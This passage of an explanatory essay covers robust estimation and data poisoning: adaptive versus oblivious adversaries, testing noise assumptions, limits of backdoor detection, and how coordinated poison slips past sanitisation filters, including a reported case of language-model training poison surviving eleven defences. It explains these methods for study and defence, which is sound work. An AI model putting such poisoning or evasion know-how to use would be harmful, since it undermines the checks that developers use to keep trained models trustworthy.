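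The accuracy a robust method loses on clean data can grow with dimension. *A Composite Divergence Approach to Robust Multivariate Estimation* (2026) examines a standard method for fitting a normal distribution that gives less weight to records that look improbable under the fitted distribution. On clean data, the method's disadvantage relative to the ordinary fit increases markedly with the number of coordinates. A version that works with pairs of coordinates and combines the results has a smaller loss that stays nearly constant. A filter avoids the loss when it finds no excess variance in the first round, because it then returns the plain mean. Anderson and Phillips likewise found that the plain mean was hard to improve on when the data were clean.

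A receiver loses the most accuracy when the data do contain errors, but of a milder kind than it assumes. If normal data are contaminated only by mean shifts, for instance, the receiver can make its error as small as it likes by collecting enough records. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) reports that, for a fixed share of bad records, reaching an error of ρ in d dimensions requires roughly d/ρ² + e^(c/ρ²) records, where c depends on that share. The exponential term does not depend on the dimension. A receiver that prepares for arbitrary corruption gives up the ability to keep reducing its error, and cannot recover it by collecting more records.

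## Whether it matters that the adversary sees the data

A receiver that keeps its data secret might hope to use weaker defences. An attacker who has never seen the good reports can't fit false ones to them, so the false reports may seem no more harmful than accidental errors.

The lake example does not support this. Suppose an adversary may replace a tenth of the 10,000 reports and wants to make the median too warm. If it can see the reports, it replaces the 1,000 coldest with very warm ones. The median moves to where the 6,000th report used to be, about 0.25 degrees too high. An oblivious adversary, who knows the true temperature but not the reports, can decide in advance to replace any report that is more than 1.28 degrees too cold. That also removes about a tenth of the reports, and the median is again 0.25 degrees too high. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error against either adversary.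 The earlier floor of 0.14 degrees was for adversaries who can only add reports, so the ability to remove good reports adds 0.11 degrees to the error, and seeing the reports adds almost nothing.

Some algorithms fare much worse against an adversary who sees the data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Suppose a program counts the heads in 10,000 coin tosses and raises a flag if the count is a multiple of 100. The flag normally goes up about 1% of the time, and an oblivious adversary who controls a tenth of the tosses can hardly change that. An adaptive one can raise the flag every time by changing at most 50 tosses.

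*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports a similar gap in an experiment. Across 20 trials, an attacker who saw the training data could raise a classifier's error in proportion to the share of data it controlled, whereas three blind strategies had no consistent effect. The experiment doesn't rule out a better blind strategy.

### Running on a random subsample

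Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that a receiver could always repair such algorithms by collecting more data and using only a random part of it. They proved this for adversaries who add records, and Blanc and Valiant later extended the result to adversaries who remove, replace or relabel them. If an algorithm needs n records to withstand an oblivious adversary, the receiver collects a larger number m, of which the adaptive adversary may corrupt the same share. The receiver then runs the original algorithm on n of these records, chosen at random.

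In the coin example, the receiver could collect a million tosses and count the heads in a random 10,000. The adversary can set the exact number of heads in the million, but the count in the subsample still varies by about 50 either way, so the adversary can no longer control whether that count is a multiple of 100.

The general proof must cover adversaries who coordinate changes across the whole list. Suppose an adaptive adversary may change half of a long list of fair coin tosses, and flips whichever result is rarer. The list is then all heads or all tails, with equal probability. No single oblivious plan can do this, because an oblivious adversary here must choose one distribution, from which the receiver gets independent draws. But an adversary could get the same result by tossing its own coin beforehand to choose between two oblivious plans, "always heads" and "always tails". Choosing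 among oblivious plans at random works no better than using the best of them, and the original algorithm already withstands the best one.

Blanc and Valiant show that after subsampling, every adaptive attack is close to a random choice among oblivious plans. They imagine revealing a modest number of randomly chosen records. Given these, small groups of the other records are nearly independent, because the revealed records account for most of the coordination. In the coin example, one revealed toss determines all the others. If the list is long enough, the revealed records also carry little information about the adversary's changes elsewhere, so the remaining records are close to what an oblivious adversary could have produced.

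The number of records this requires is of the order

m = n⁴ · (ln D)² / τ⁴,

where D is the number of values that a corrupted record could take and τ is the permitted difference in the probability of any outcome. If the adversary can only flip yes-or-no labels, D is 2. If it can replace a record with anything b bits long, ln D is about 0.7b. Even with D = 2, n = 100 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 500 billion records before constants. It covers every possible algorithm, though, and many need far less. *Statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through averages, need no subsampling at all. Blanc, Lange and colleagues note that, as far as they know, this class can express every algorithm that anyone had proved robust to adversarial noise.

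Seeing the data also gives the adversary little extra power when the receiver only has to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that an adaptive adversary is then about as powerful as an oblivious one who controls a very slightly larger share of the data. The exact share can matter much more, because for some pairs of distributions, a tiny increase in it greatly increases the number of records needed, and a test tuned to a share that is slightly too low fails completely.

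At best, keeping a dataset secret lets the receiver get by with less data. Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data are not much more robust than public data, while Canonne and colleagues call secrecy a potential partial defence against poisoning. These views are compatible. A crawler that can always fetch more pages gains little from secrecy if the share of bad pages stays the same. A hospital with 1,000 scans may gain more, because it can't collect a trillion more scans. Subsampling does not lower the share of bad records, so it does not lower the error floor.

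### Tasks where seeing the data helps

Canonne and colleagues found a natural problem in which an oblivious adversary really is easier to withstand. In *mean testing*, the receiver decides whether the mean of normal data in d dimensions is exactly zero or at least a distance α from zero. It could use such a test to check whether the lake still matches last year's map, by subtracting that map from each new one. With clean data this takes about √d/α² records, far fewer than the d/α² needed to estimate the new map. With a share ε of bad records, the number needed is the largest of the following terms, up to logarithmic factors:

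| Adversary | Terms |
|---|---|
| Oblivious | √d/α²; dε³/α⁴; the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dε/α² |
| Adaptive | √d/α²; dε²/α⁴ |

For maps of 10,000 places, with α = 0.01 and almost 1% of the maps bad, this comes to about a million maps against the oblivious adversary and 100 million against the adaptive one. In general the gap can be as wide as n against n^(4/3). Clean data would also require about a million maps, so the oblivious adversary adds almost nothing to the number needed. Against the adaptive adversary, testing takes as many maps as estimating the whole map, a task for which the two adversaries are equally hard to withstand.

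This is because the standard test adds up all the records and measures the length of the total. The random errors in the good maps add up to a vector in a random direction. An adaptive adversary can see that direction and align its own maps with or against it to change the length of the total. An oblivious adversary has to guess the direction, and in d = 10,000 dimensions a guess is almost always nearly perpendicular to the vector, with a correlation of about 1/√d, or 0.01.

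The receiver can lose this advantage by cleaning the data. If it looks at all the maps and then removes suspicious ones, which good maps remain depends on the bad ones, much as if the adversary had seen the data. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data at random, using one part to decide what counts as suspicious and removing records only from the other.

Even so, their test against the oblivious adversary has a step too slow to run on large data. They also give a fast test, but it needs as many records as the adaptive case requires, and they prove that no "low-degree" algorithm, a class that includes many fast methods, can work with fewer, even in Huber's model. For a receiver with ordinary computing power, the gap between the two adversaries in mean testing probably disappears.

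Blanc and Valiant describe a second task, estimating the size of a set from random draws. Suppose a receiver wants to know how many different pages a website serves, and each request returns one at random. In 2,000 requests, it should see about two pairs of identical pages if the site has a million pages and about 200 if it has 10,000. An oblivious adversary who hides up to half of the pages cannot disguise such a large difference. An adaptive adversary who can delete up to half of the sample can disguise it by deleting the repeats. To estimate the size of a set of up to N items, the receiver needs about √N draws against the first adversary and about N against the second. The exponent of 4 in the subsampling formula might be lowered, but this gap means it cannot go below 2.

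Removing duplicates is also a routine step in preparing training data. Software that does this before anyone has counted the duplicates acts as an adaptive adversary, even though no one intends harm.

On infinite domains the gap can be unlimited. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a task that a receiver can solve when an oblivious adversary adds records, but can't solve with any amount of data when an adaptive one does. Most records are blank, a few are items from an unknown list, and a very few give that list's number in an infinite catalogue. One genuine number identifies the list. An adaptive adversary who can delete records removes all the numbers, and one who can only add records inserts what a rival list would have produced. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived". The result doesn't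 contradict the equivalence theorem, because ln D is infinite here.

Subsampling can also do more harm than good. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary who reads n clean examples and then adds more, all correctly labelled. With n additions, the adversary can raise the expected error of a well-known, close-to-optimal learning algorithm to 25%. If the adversary chooses the additions without seeing the clean examples, the algorithm keeps its guarantee. Picking a rule that fits every example is safe in both cases, because correct labels never contradict the correct rule. This method's error is higher than the best possible by at most a logarithmic factor, and subsampling would discard far more data than avoiding that factor justifies. Larsen and colleagues point out that honest curators also choose extra data after studying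 what they already have, which creates the same kind of dependence.

### What contradictions give away

For labelled data, a nasty adversary can remove the examples that hinder it, while a malicious one can corrupt only examples selected at random. How much this difference matters depends on what the learner knows about its inputs.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues prove that whether the adversary sees the data matters little if the learner must work for any distribution of inputs. They convert a fast learner with error e under malicious noise at rate η into one with error of about e(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. Removing examples has the same effect as drawing the inputs from a slightly different distribution, which such a learner can already handle, and subsampling deals with the adversary's ability to see the data. With η = 0.1, the formula converts the 11% error floor for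 deterministic rules under malicious noise to 20%, which is exactly the floor under nasty noise. Blanc later showed that the formula is also exact for randomised rules, where 5.6% becomes 15%, so no general conversion can do better.

If the inputs follow one known distribution, fast learners can sometimes tolerate arbitrarily more malicious noise than nasty noise. For any ratio r, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a problem that a fast algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

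In their construction, the labels of some inputs give the bits of a code word. The labels of all the other inputs look random to anyone without a key that depends on the code word. Suppose only 20 of the code word's 1,000 bits are ones. A nasty adversary finds the examples that show those ones and changes those labels to zeros. The learner then sees 1,000 zeros whatever the code word was, so it learns nothing about the key.

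A malicious adversary can only insert an example that gives a bit as 0 when another example gives it as 1. The learner can see the contradiction, as with the two records about the closed account, and treat the bit as missing. The code works even with a large share of the bits missing, because the rest narrow the code word to a short list. The learner can then test each candidate against the other labels.

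Many learning methods ignore this evidence. For instance, if a method adds up votes for and against each label, a contradictory pair cancels out and doesn't affect the result. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that for all methods that ignore such pairs, malicious and nasty noise are equivalent to within a factor of two in the noise rate. A malicious adversary can insert the opposite of a true example to cancel it, then insert a false example elsewhere, so it needs two insertions to do what a nasty adversary does with one replacement. A fast method that ignores contradictory pairs and tolerates malicious noise at rate η therefore yields one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. It is not known whether using contradictions ever helps this much outside artificial problems.

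A contradictory pair is evidence of an error only if each input has one correct label, and even then it doesn't show that the error was deliberate. If clerks flip 10% of labels at random, the labels on two copies of the same scan will disagree 18% of the time. The two answers about "last year" in the shared agent memory also contradicted each other, although both were right for the people who had asked. Still, a shared memory that lets agents add notes but never overwrite them would keep such conflicts visible.

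### Structured and arbitrary error

The equivalence theorem has a limit that explains why the adversary's ignorance of the data protects the receiver so little. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which records will appear, but it can plan a different response to each possible record. The rule for replacing cold lake reports was such a plan. Random label flips and mean shifts don't allow this kind of planning, because chance decides part of each error regardless of what the record contains.

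The intruder who changes the thermometers' offsets sets them before seeing any readings. This leaves intact the random scatter that the receiver relies on, so there is no error floor. If the intruder could see each reading first, it could change that reading to any number it liked, which would destroy the scatter and bring back the error floor.

The same distinction between structured and arbitrary error applies to labels. Random flips leave no error floor, but an adversary who chooses which labels to change does. According to Blanc, that floor is the same whether the adversary chooses before or after seeing the data.

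## What a statistical test can reveal about the kind of error

A receiver often has to choose a learning method before it knows what kind of error its data contain. Random label flips allow fast methods, but flips chosen by an adversary can make learning far slower. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient test of whether a training set fits the assumptions of a noise model.

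The test concerns a simple type of classifier called a *halfspace*, which multiplies each measurement in a record by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on the sign of the total. With two measurements per record, a straight line separates the yes answers from the no answers. The test assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction and that the labels have Massart noise, which means the chance that a label is flipped may vary between records but stays under a fixed bound below one half.

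Nobody can test for this kind of noise directly. To check that every label has the same chance of being wrong, for example, the receiver would need several labels for each possible input, but in continuous data no input appears twice. Goel and colleagues therefore test only the consequences of the noise model that matter for learning.

Their algorithm is a *tester-learner*, which either rejects the data or accepts them and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two conditions:

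- *Soundness*: if the algorithm accepts, its classifier very probably has an error of at most opt + r, where opt is the lowest error of any halfspace and r is a margin that the user sets.
- *Completeness*: if the data really follow the assumed input distribution and noise model, the algorithm very probably accepts.

Soundness must hold for every distribution the data could have, including one that an attacker designed. Completeness rules out an algorithm that is sound only because it rejects everything.

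### How the test works

The algorithm first runs an existing learning method for Massart noise to get a candidate classifier. It then has to show that no other halfspace fits the labels much better. It cannot try them all, because the number of halfspaces to check grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

Suppose the candidate disagrees with 1,000 of the labels on 10,000 scans, and a rival gives different answers from the candidate on 500 scans. If the candidate's 1,000 mismatches are spread evenly across the scans, about 50 of them fall among those 500. The rival would match these 50 labels but disagree with the other 450, so it would disagree with 1,400 labels in total. If an outdated code book had concentrated the mismatches in one kind of scan, 400 of them might fall among the 500. The rival would then disagree with only 700 labels, and the candidate would be a poor choice.

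The *disagreement test* rules this out for every rival at once. For normally distributed inputs, the share of inputs on which two halfspaces disagree depends only on the angle between their boundaries. The test checks that this relation approximately holds, both among all the inputs and among those where the candidate disagrees with the label. It cuts the data into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary. In each strip, it compares simple averages, such as the average product of two measurements, with the values expected from a normal distribution. There are few enough averages to check them all.

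This works for random classification noise, but it can reject valid Massart noise. If annotators err more on blurred scans, the mismatches are not distributed like the scans as a whole. Goel and colleagues get around this by treating Massart noise as if labels were flipped at random at the maximum rate everywhere and some of the errors were then corrected. The remaining errors are an evenly spread set with some removed. Their *spectral test* therefore checks only that no region contains too many mismatches, and allows regions with too few. Like the filter for means, it looks for excess variance by computing eigenvalues, here for products of several measurements within each strip.

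The table compares running times for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. Here d is the number of measurements, and the exponents leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Noise | Learning without a test | Learning with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, flip rate a fixed amount below one half | Polynomial in d and 1/r | Polynomial in d and 1/r |
| Massart, flip rate up to one half | d^(log(1/r)), times a factor that depends only on r | d^(1/r²) |
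| Adversarial label noise | d^(1/r²) | d^(1/r²) |

With 100 measurements (d) and a margin (r) of 0.1, d^(1/r²) is 10^200, more steps than any computer could run. Goel and colleagues suggest running the fast test first and using a slower method only if the test rejects. If it does, the receiver may still have to use a fast method, whose error can be several times the lowest possible.

### What acceptance and rejection mean

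When the algorithm accepts, its classifier is nearly optimal on the data it received, even if those data are completely arbitrary. Acceptance does not show that the errors were honest, because a saboteur who chose at random which labels to flip would pass the test.

The classifier may also be wrong on the clean data. Suppose an attacker picks a false halfspace that differs from the true one on 5% of scans, and relabels all of those scans to match it. The labels then fit the false halfspace perfectly, so the algorithm would accept them and certify a classifier with an error close to zero. In general, changing a share ε of the labels can change any rule's measured error by at most ε, so a certified classifier is within 2ε + r of the best error on the clean labels. With ε = 0.1 and a tiny r, that is 20 percentage points, the same as the floor for deterministic rules under adversarial label noise.

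A rejection does not prove malice either. According to *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026), the original form of testable learning may reject data that deviate only slightly from the assumed input distribution. A hospital with unusual patients could trigger a rejection even if all its labels were correct. Newer "tolerant" methods accept distributions close to the assumed one, but they still need to assume one. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) attributes much of the field's success to convenient mathematical properties of distributions such as the normal, but the distributions of text and photographs have no such simple description.

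*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to halfspaces whose boundary is off-centre, as it would be for a disease that few patients have. The algorithm's running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential, and there is evidence that no algorithm can be much faster, even without a test.

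They also found that testing gets much harder as the maximum flip rate η approaches one half. The number of records their method needs grows roughly as d^(1/β²), where β = 1 − 2η. Ignoring constants, the exponent is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages, cannot avoid this kind of growth. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) describes such work as part of a wider effort to build algorithms that check their own assumptions, including those about label quality.

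### Labels that only look random

When the flip rate is exactly one half, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong. Ordinary learning is then trivial because no rule can beat chance, so any rule will do. But a tester-learner must accept these random labels and still never certify a useless classifier when a better one exists.

Telling random errors from deliberate ones is difficult because an adversary can produce labels that some halfspace predicts better than chance, but that no known fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. An efficient tester-learner would expose such labels. The receiver could run it and, if it accepts the data, measure the error of the classifier it outputs. An error of about one half would indicate coin tosses, while a rejection or a clearly lower error would indicate hidden structure.

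Goel and colleagues conclude that no efficient tester-learner exists for this case if, as cryptographers commonly assume, the *learning with errors* problem takes close to exponential time to solve. The problem is to tell equations with small random mistakes from purely random numbers. Goel and colleagues give a separate proof for statistical query algorithms that does not depend on this assumption.

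Unlike in the two-lakes argument, the data here contain the answer. A receiver with enough records and unlimited computing time could find it, but the amount of computation required is the obstacle.

### How much an undetected imitator can change

A poisoner could also try to make poison look like honest error, but doing so limits how much the poison can change an average. The proof needs little more than the definition of total variation distance.

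Suppose a share ε of the records in a file are bad and the rest come from a clean distribution. If the bad records are honest errors, they follow a distribution H, and if they are poison, they follow Q. An honest file and a poisoned file differ only in their bad records, so the total variation distance between the distributions of their records is

τ = ε × (total variation distance between H and Q).

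Replacing honest errors with poison changes the expected value of any quantity that lies between −1 and 1 by at most 2τ. An example is a score from −1 to 1 for how strongly a document favours a product. If ε is 0.1 and the distance between H and Q is 0.5, then τ is 0.05 and the expected score changes by at most 0.1.

A receiver that knows H, Q and the clean distribution can find the set of values whose probability differs most between H and Q, and count the records in it. The expected share of records in this set differs by τ between honest and poisoned files. For n independent records, the standard error of the observed share is at most 1/(2√n). With n = 4/τ² records, or 1,600 in this example, a cutoff halfway between the two expected shares is at least two standard errors from each, so the receiver judges the file correctly about 98% of the time.

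A poisoner who wants to escape this test on n records must keep τ below about 2/√n, which limits the change in the average to about 4/√n. The sampling error of the average can be as large as 1/√n. In a file of 10,000 records, undetected poison could move the average by at most about 0.04, while chance alone could easily move it by 0.01.

Testing the readings limits only the harm that poison does beyond what honest errors would have done. An attacker who imitates the errors caused by the lake's faulty calibration file passes every test, but raises the average no more than the file itself would.

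Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study *backdoors*, planted features that make a trained model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever they appear. They prove that even a detector that knows both the honest and the poisoned distributions has an error probability of at least ½ − nτ/2, where n is the number of records and τ is the fraction poisoned. It therefore needs at least on the order of 1/τ records to do much better than guessing. That many can be enough if the poison includes values that honest records never take, because a single such value reveals it. If the distributions overlap, the detector may need on the order of 1/τ² records.

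### Where the argument breaks down

The receiver rarely knows H, and an attacker has no reason to reveal Q. Pichler and colleagues examine a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly but must work against any poison sufficiently different from it. If the number of possible records is infinite, every such detector, given any fixed amount of training data, does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and poison.

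Suppose, for example, that clean records are spread evenly over a vast number of possible values, and the attacker uses only a random 1% of those values. Each poisoned record looks as ordinary as any other, so the receiver can notice a problem only once values repeat more often than they should. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, Pichler and colleagues' formula then requires more than 10^943 training images for an error probability of 10%.

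Real images are far from evenly spread, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific situations. Their result rules out only a detector that works without any assumption about the attacker. They also object that almost all researchers test defences only on models that contain backdoors, and do not report how often the defences raise false alarms on clean models. A receiver that wants to separate poison from honest error needs to know both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

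The imitation argument also assumes independent records. Suppose an attacker draws a single error from the distribution that the lake's 1,000 very imprecise thermometers follow, and adds it to all 1,000 readings. Each of the attacker's readings has exactly the same distribution as an honest one, so τ is zero, but together they distort the average as much as a shared random offset did earlier. A test that compared the readings with one another would detect 1,000 of them bunched together, but a test of single readings would not.

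A third weakness is that an average can hide harm to rare cases. Suppose ten of 10,000 scans show a rare disease and an attacker changes the labels of all ten. The classifier may then misdiagnose every patient with the disease, but its overall error rises by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. The receiver could apply the argument to those ten scans separately, but with so few records the sampling error is around 0.3, so the argument guarantees almost nothing.

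In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) discuss a conjecture about such targeted attacks. Suppose a dataset has N records, and the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular case right. Under the conjecture, the data can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned records for that case, so cases that need more examples to learn would be easier to corrupt. In a dataset of a million records, a case that takes 10,000 examples to learn would be safe only up to about 100 poisoned records, or 0.01% of the data.

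### Filters and coordinated poison

Many developers try to remove poison before training by discarding records that look unusual (*data sanitisation*). Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five automatic methods. Each scored records by how far they lay from the others or how badly a model fitted them, and removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. They added only 3% poisoned records, but the error of a spam detector trained on Enron emails still rose from 3% to 24%, and the error of a film review classifier rose from 12% to 29%.

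Koh and colleagues explain that anomaly detectors are good at finding anomalies that arise independently, such as those from natural noise. But an attacker can coordinate poisoned records so that each one appears normal. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that common sanitisation methods assume poison lies far from clean data, which isn't true of stronger attacks.

A rise of 21 percentage points from 3% poison does not contradict the imitation argument, because a trained classifier is not the average of a bounded quantity. Training minimised a penalty that grows without limit as a record moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few records could shift the boundary a long way. Koh and colleagues point out that if a learner could minimise the number of errors directly, a share ε of poison would add at most ε/(1 − ε) to its error on the training data, or about 3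 points here. However, that minimisation is computationally hard in general. The five sanitisation methods were also much weaker than a test that knows both H and Q.

These experiments assumed a well-informed attacker that saw the clean training data and the test data, and knew how the defender would train the classifier. When the defender trained it somewhat differently, the attacks still worked against four of the methods, but in that case removing the records that the model fitted worst reduced the damage considerably.

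*Sever* (2018) describes a defence that did much better on the same emails by examining how each record would change the model instead of how unusual the record is. It trains a classifier, calculates the change each record would make to it, and applies a filter like the one for means to these changes. In tests against many variants of the attack by Koh and colleagues, its highest error with 1% poison was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences. With 3% poison, the error stayed under 7% for 42 of 48 variants but reached 13.5% for one of the others. The filter could detect some poisoned records only after removing the rest, and an extra round of filtering brought the error for the six difficult variants down to at most 7.4%. However, these attacks were not designed to evade Sever, and Koh and colleagues suggested attacking it directly to test its robustness.

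The damage also depends on the data. Suya and colleagues tried the best available attacks on several datasets without any defence. With 3% poison, the error on the Enron emails rose by more than 30 percentage points, but the error in telling a handwritten 6 from a 9, or a 1 from a 7, rose by less than 4. They found that poisoning does less damage when the classes are far apart, each class varies little and there are tight limits on what a poisoned record can look like. A small effect on accuracy therefore does not rule out poisoning, since the data may be hard to damage.

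Newer attacks can also get past checks on text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that poison in text used to train language models survived 11 defences that work on the data, and that even a defender who knew exactly how the attacker had placed the poison could not filter it out. The paper recommends examining the trained model as well.

A developer can calculate the most harm that poisoning within a given limit could do. Earlier calculations for neural networks often overestimated this harm, so they could fail to certify a safe model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method that calculates it exactly for ordinary training under a broad class of attacks. The developer does not need to decide which records are poisoned, and the certificate also covers honest errors within the same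 limit.

### Planted and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, no method can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature. In one experiment, the researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Every label was still correct, and a cat in a hat is a plausible picture. But a classifier trained on these photographs became more likely to label an image "cat" when it showed a hat on something else.

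They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet label it "tennis ball", whatever else the photograph showed. Other researchers had found the same kind of effect with deer antlers in a different dataset. These triggers arose naturally from correctly labelled photographs, but anyone who discovered them could use them like a planted backdoor.

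Every defence therefore depends on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind several kinds. Some defences depend on poisoned records forming a separate group in the model's internal representation, and others on the trigger being small. A third kind assumes that learning the poisoned records does not help a model with clean ones, but this assumption can fail if the poisoned records carry correct labels. Methods that certify safety may need every important natural feature to appear in more records than an attacker can change. Real data often do not meet this requirement, because many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few records.

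Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much a model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set includes one more such example. They argue that a trigger must strongly influence the output to be effective. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

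They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in eight settings where 1.5% to 10% of the training data was poisoned. For each setting, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data to estimate how strongly each image influenced the others. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. After they removed the images with the highest scores and trained again, that accuracy rose to 83–85% in all eight settings. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

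The assumption failed at first in a setting with 5% poison. Models trained on half of the data had learned the trigger so thoroughly that more poisoned images made no difference, which made the trigger's measured strength almost zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem, but the researchers recognised the failure because they knew which images they had poisoned, and a receiver would not know this.

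The method also removes many honest images. In the settings with 1.5% poison, Khaddaj and colleagues discarded 10% of the images, so at least 85% of those they discarded were clean. If a dataset contains no backdoor, its strongest feature is a natural one, and the method would remove images that contain it. This may be acceptable to a receiver that wants to limit how much any one feature can control the model, since a natural feature such as a tennis ball can be as dangerous as a planted trigger. But the method does not show whether anyone meant to cause harm. A photographer who likes cats in hats could supply the same pictures as an attacker, and the receiver would need information from outside the pictures, such as who sent them and why, to distinguish the two.

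## Evidence about the source and how to act on it

When a receiver cannot determine intent from the data alone, it can consider who sent the data, what the sender gains if the data are accepted, and what the sender has done before.

*Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors* (Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan, 2025) outlines a program that would weigh such evidence for errors in personal data used in automated decisions, such as those about loans and hiring. The program would start from a list of errors that other software has already found. It would give each error e an *intent score* I(e) between 0 and 1, where a high score means the error was probably deliberate, and a separate score for how much the error changed the decision.

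### Scoring intent

The intent score is a weighted sum of signals. The table lists the main signals, each with an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What makes an error look deliberate | How an honest error can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The field affects something the sender wants, as income does on a loan form | People also mistype their income |
| Effect on the outcome | The error changes the model's decision | The case was borderline, so a small slip was enough |
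| Rarity | The value is unusual for that field | Someone entered a yearly figure as a monthly one |
| Distance from the true value | The value is far from the truth, whereas a small difference suggests a slip | The sender misunderstood the question |
| Effort | The change is only just large enough to alter the decision | A slip happened to cross the threshold |
| Coordination | Similar people deviate in the same field | They all used the same faulty form |

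Another piece of evidence is whether the source could have changed the data. Applicants enter their own income and job title but cannot set their credit score, which comes from elsewhere. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues therefore treat an error in a field like the credit score as more likely to be a processing fault. This reasoning works for dishonest applicants but not for an insider, who may be able to alter any field in the database.

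To show how hard the problem is, the researchers altered a few records in a well-known census dataset that a model uses to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Swapping the first two digits of one man's capital gain, from 2,635 to 6,235, changed the model's prediction from below $50,000 to above it. Changing another man's occupation from protective services to tech support had the same effect. In a third record, they changed a man's education from high-school graduate to doctorate and his country from Mexico to the United States, but the prediction stayed the same.

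If we judge by effect on the outcome, the swapped digits and the false occupation are equally suspicious, and the invented doctorate looks innocent. The swapped digits are close to the true value, which suggests a typing error. But a careful cheat would also aim for a small change with a large effect, and Abdelmaksoud and colleagues want their program to flag that combination. Whether the swapped digits are judged an error or deliberate then depends on how much weight each signal gets. Nobody can fit the weights to known cases, because real datasets don't record why people entered false values.

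The researchers also altered the records of a group of four married men from the Philippines. They changed the number that encodes each man's education to the one for ninth grade, left the written degree unchanged, and deleted one man's capital gain. The model then predicted a low income for all four. An insider discriminating against the group could have made these changes, but software that garbled one column for one batch of forms could do much the same. The mismatch between the degree and its number shows that something is wrong in each record, but not who caused it.

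An entry correctly judged to be deliberate may still not be malicious. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues mention people who hide their ethnicity from a system they expect to be unfair, and people who enter 0 for their blood pressure to keep it private. Both groups act deliberately, but only the first is trying to change a decision.

The paper by Abdelmaksoud and colleagues is a research agenda. They had not yet built the program and report no tests of whether its scores separate deliberate errors from accidents. They plan to test it on errors they insert themselves, which may not resemble real deliberate errors. They also concede that an attacker with full knowledge of the system and the data could imitate ordinary mistakes closely enough to defeat most of the signals.

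An informative signal can also leave the receiver unsure. Suppose one error in 100 on loan forms is deliberate, and 80% of deliberate errors change the decision, compared with 10% of honest ones. Among 10,000 errors, 80 deliberate ones and 990 honest ones would change the decision. An error that changes the decision therefore has a 7.5% chance of being deliberate, up from 1% before the receiver knew its effect.

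### A sender's record

Several errors from one sender are more informative than one. If a shop's weighing mistakes were independent and as likely to favour the customer as the shop, the chance of ten in a row favouring the shop would be one in 1,024. Ten such mistakes are strong evidence against independent slips, but they are no evidence against a scale that always reads heavy, because such a scale would favour the shop every time.

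The receiver can learn more by changing the sender's situation. It could tell a hospital that its code book is outdated. An honest hospital would probably switch to the new one, and a hospital that kept using the old codes could no longer claim it didn't know about the change. The receiver could also announce that some reports will not count towards any decision. Errors from a faulty scale would still appear in those reports, but a cheat would have no reason to falsify them. Neither test is conclusive, since a cheat who suspects a test can behave like an honest sender until it is over.

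Wikipedia has a system called ORES that scores intent separately from harm. It rates edits as people make them (Halfaker, *ORES*, 2019). According to *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019), one score estimates whether an edit is damaging and another whether it was made in good faith. ORES learned from the judgements of Wikipedia's community, so it predicts how other editors would see an edit, which may differ from what the person intended.

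The 2019 study used these scores to examine edits made through Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from. The average estimated chance of good faith was 72.5% for Tor users, 70.5% for first-time editors and 82.8% for registered editors. By these scores, there was slightly more reason to block first-time editors as likely vandals than to block Tor users. The model also rated only 72.1% of registered editors' edits as non-damaging. If we read these estimates as shares of edits, at least a tenth of registered editors' edits were damaging but made in good faith.

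### What signatures and provenance establish

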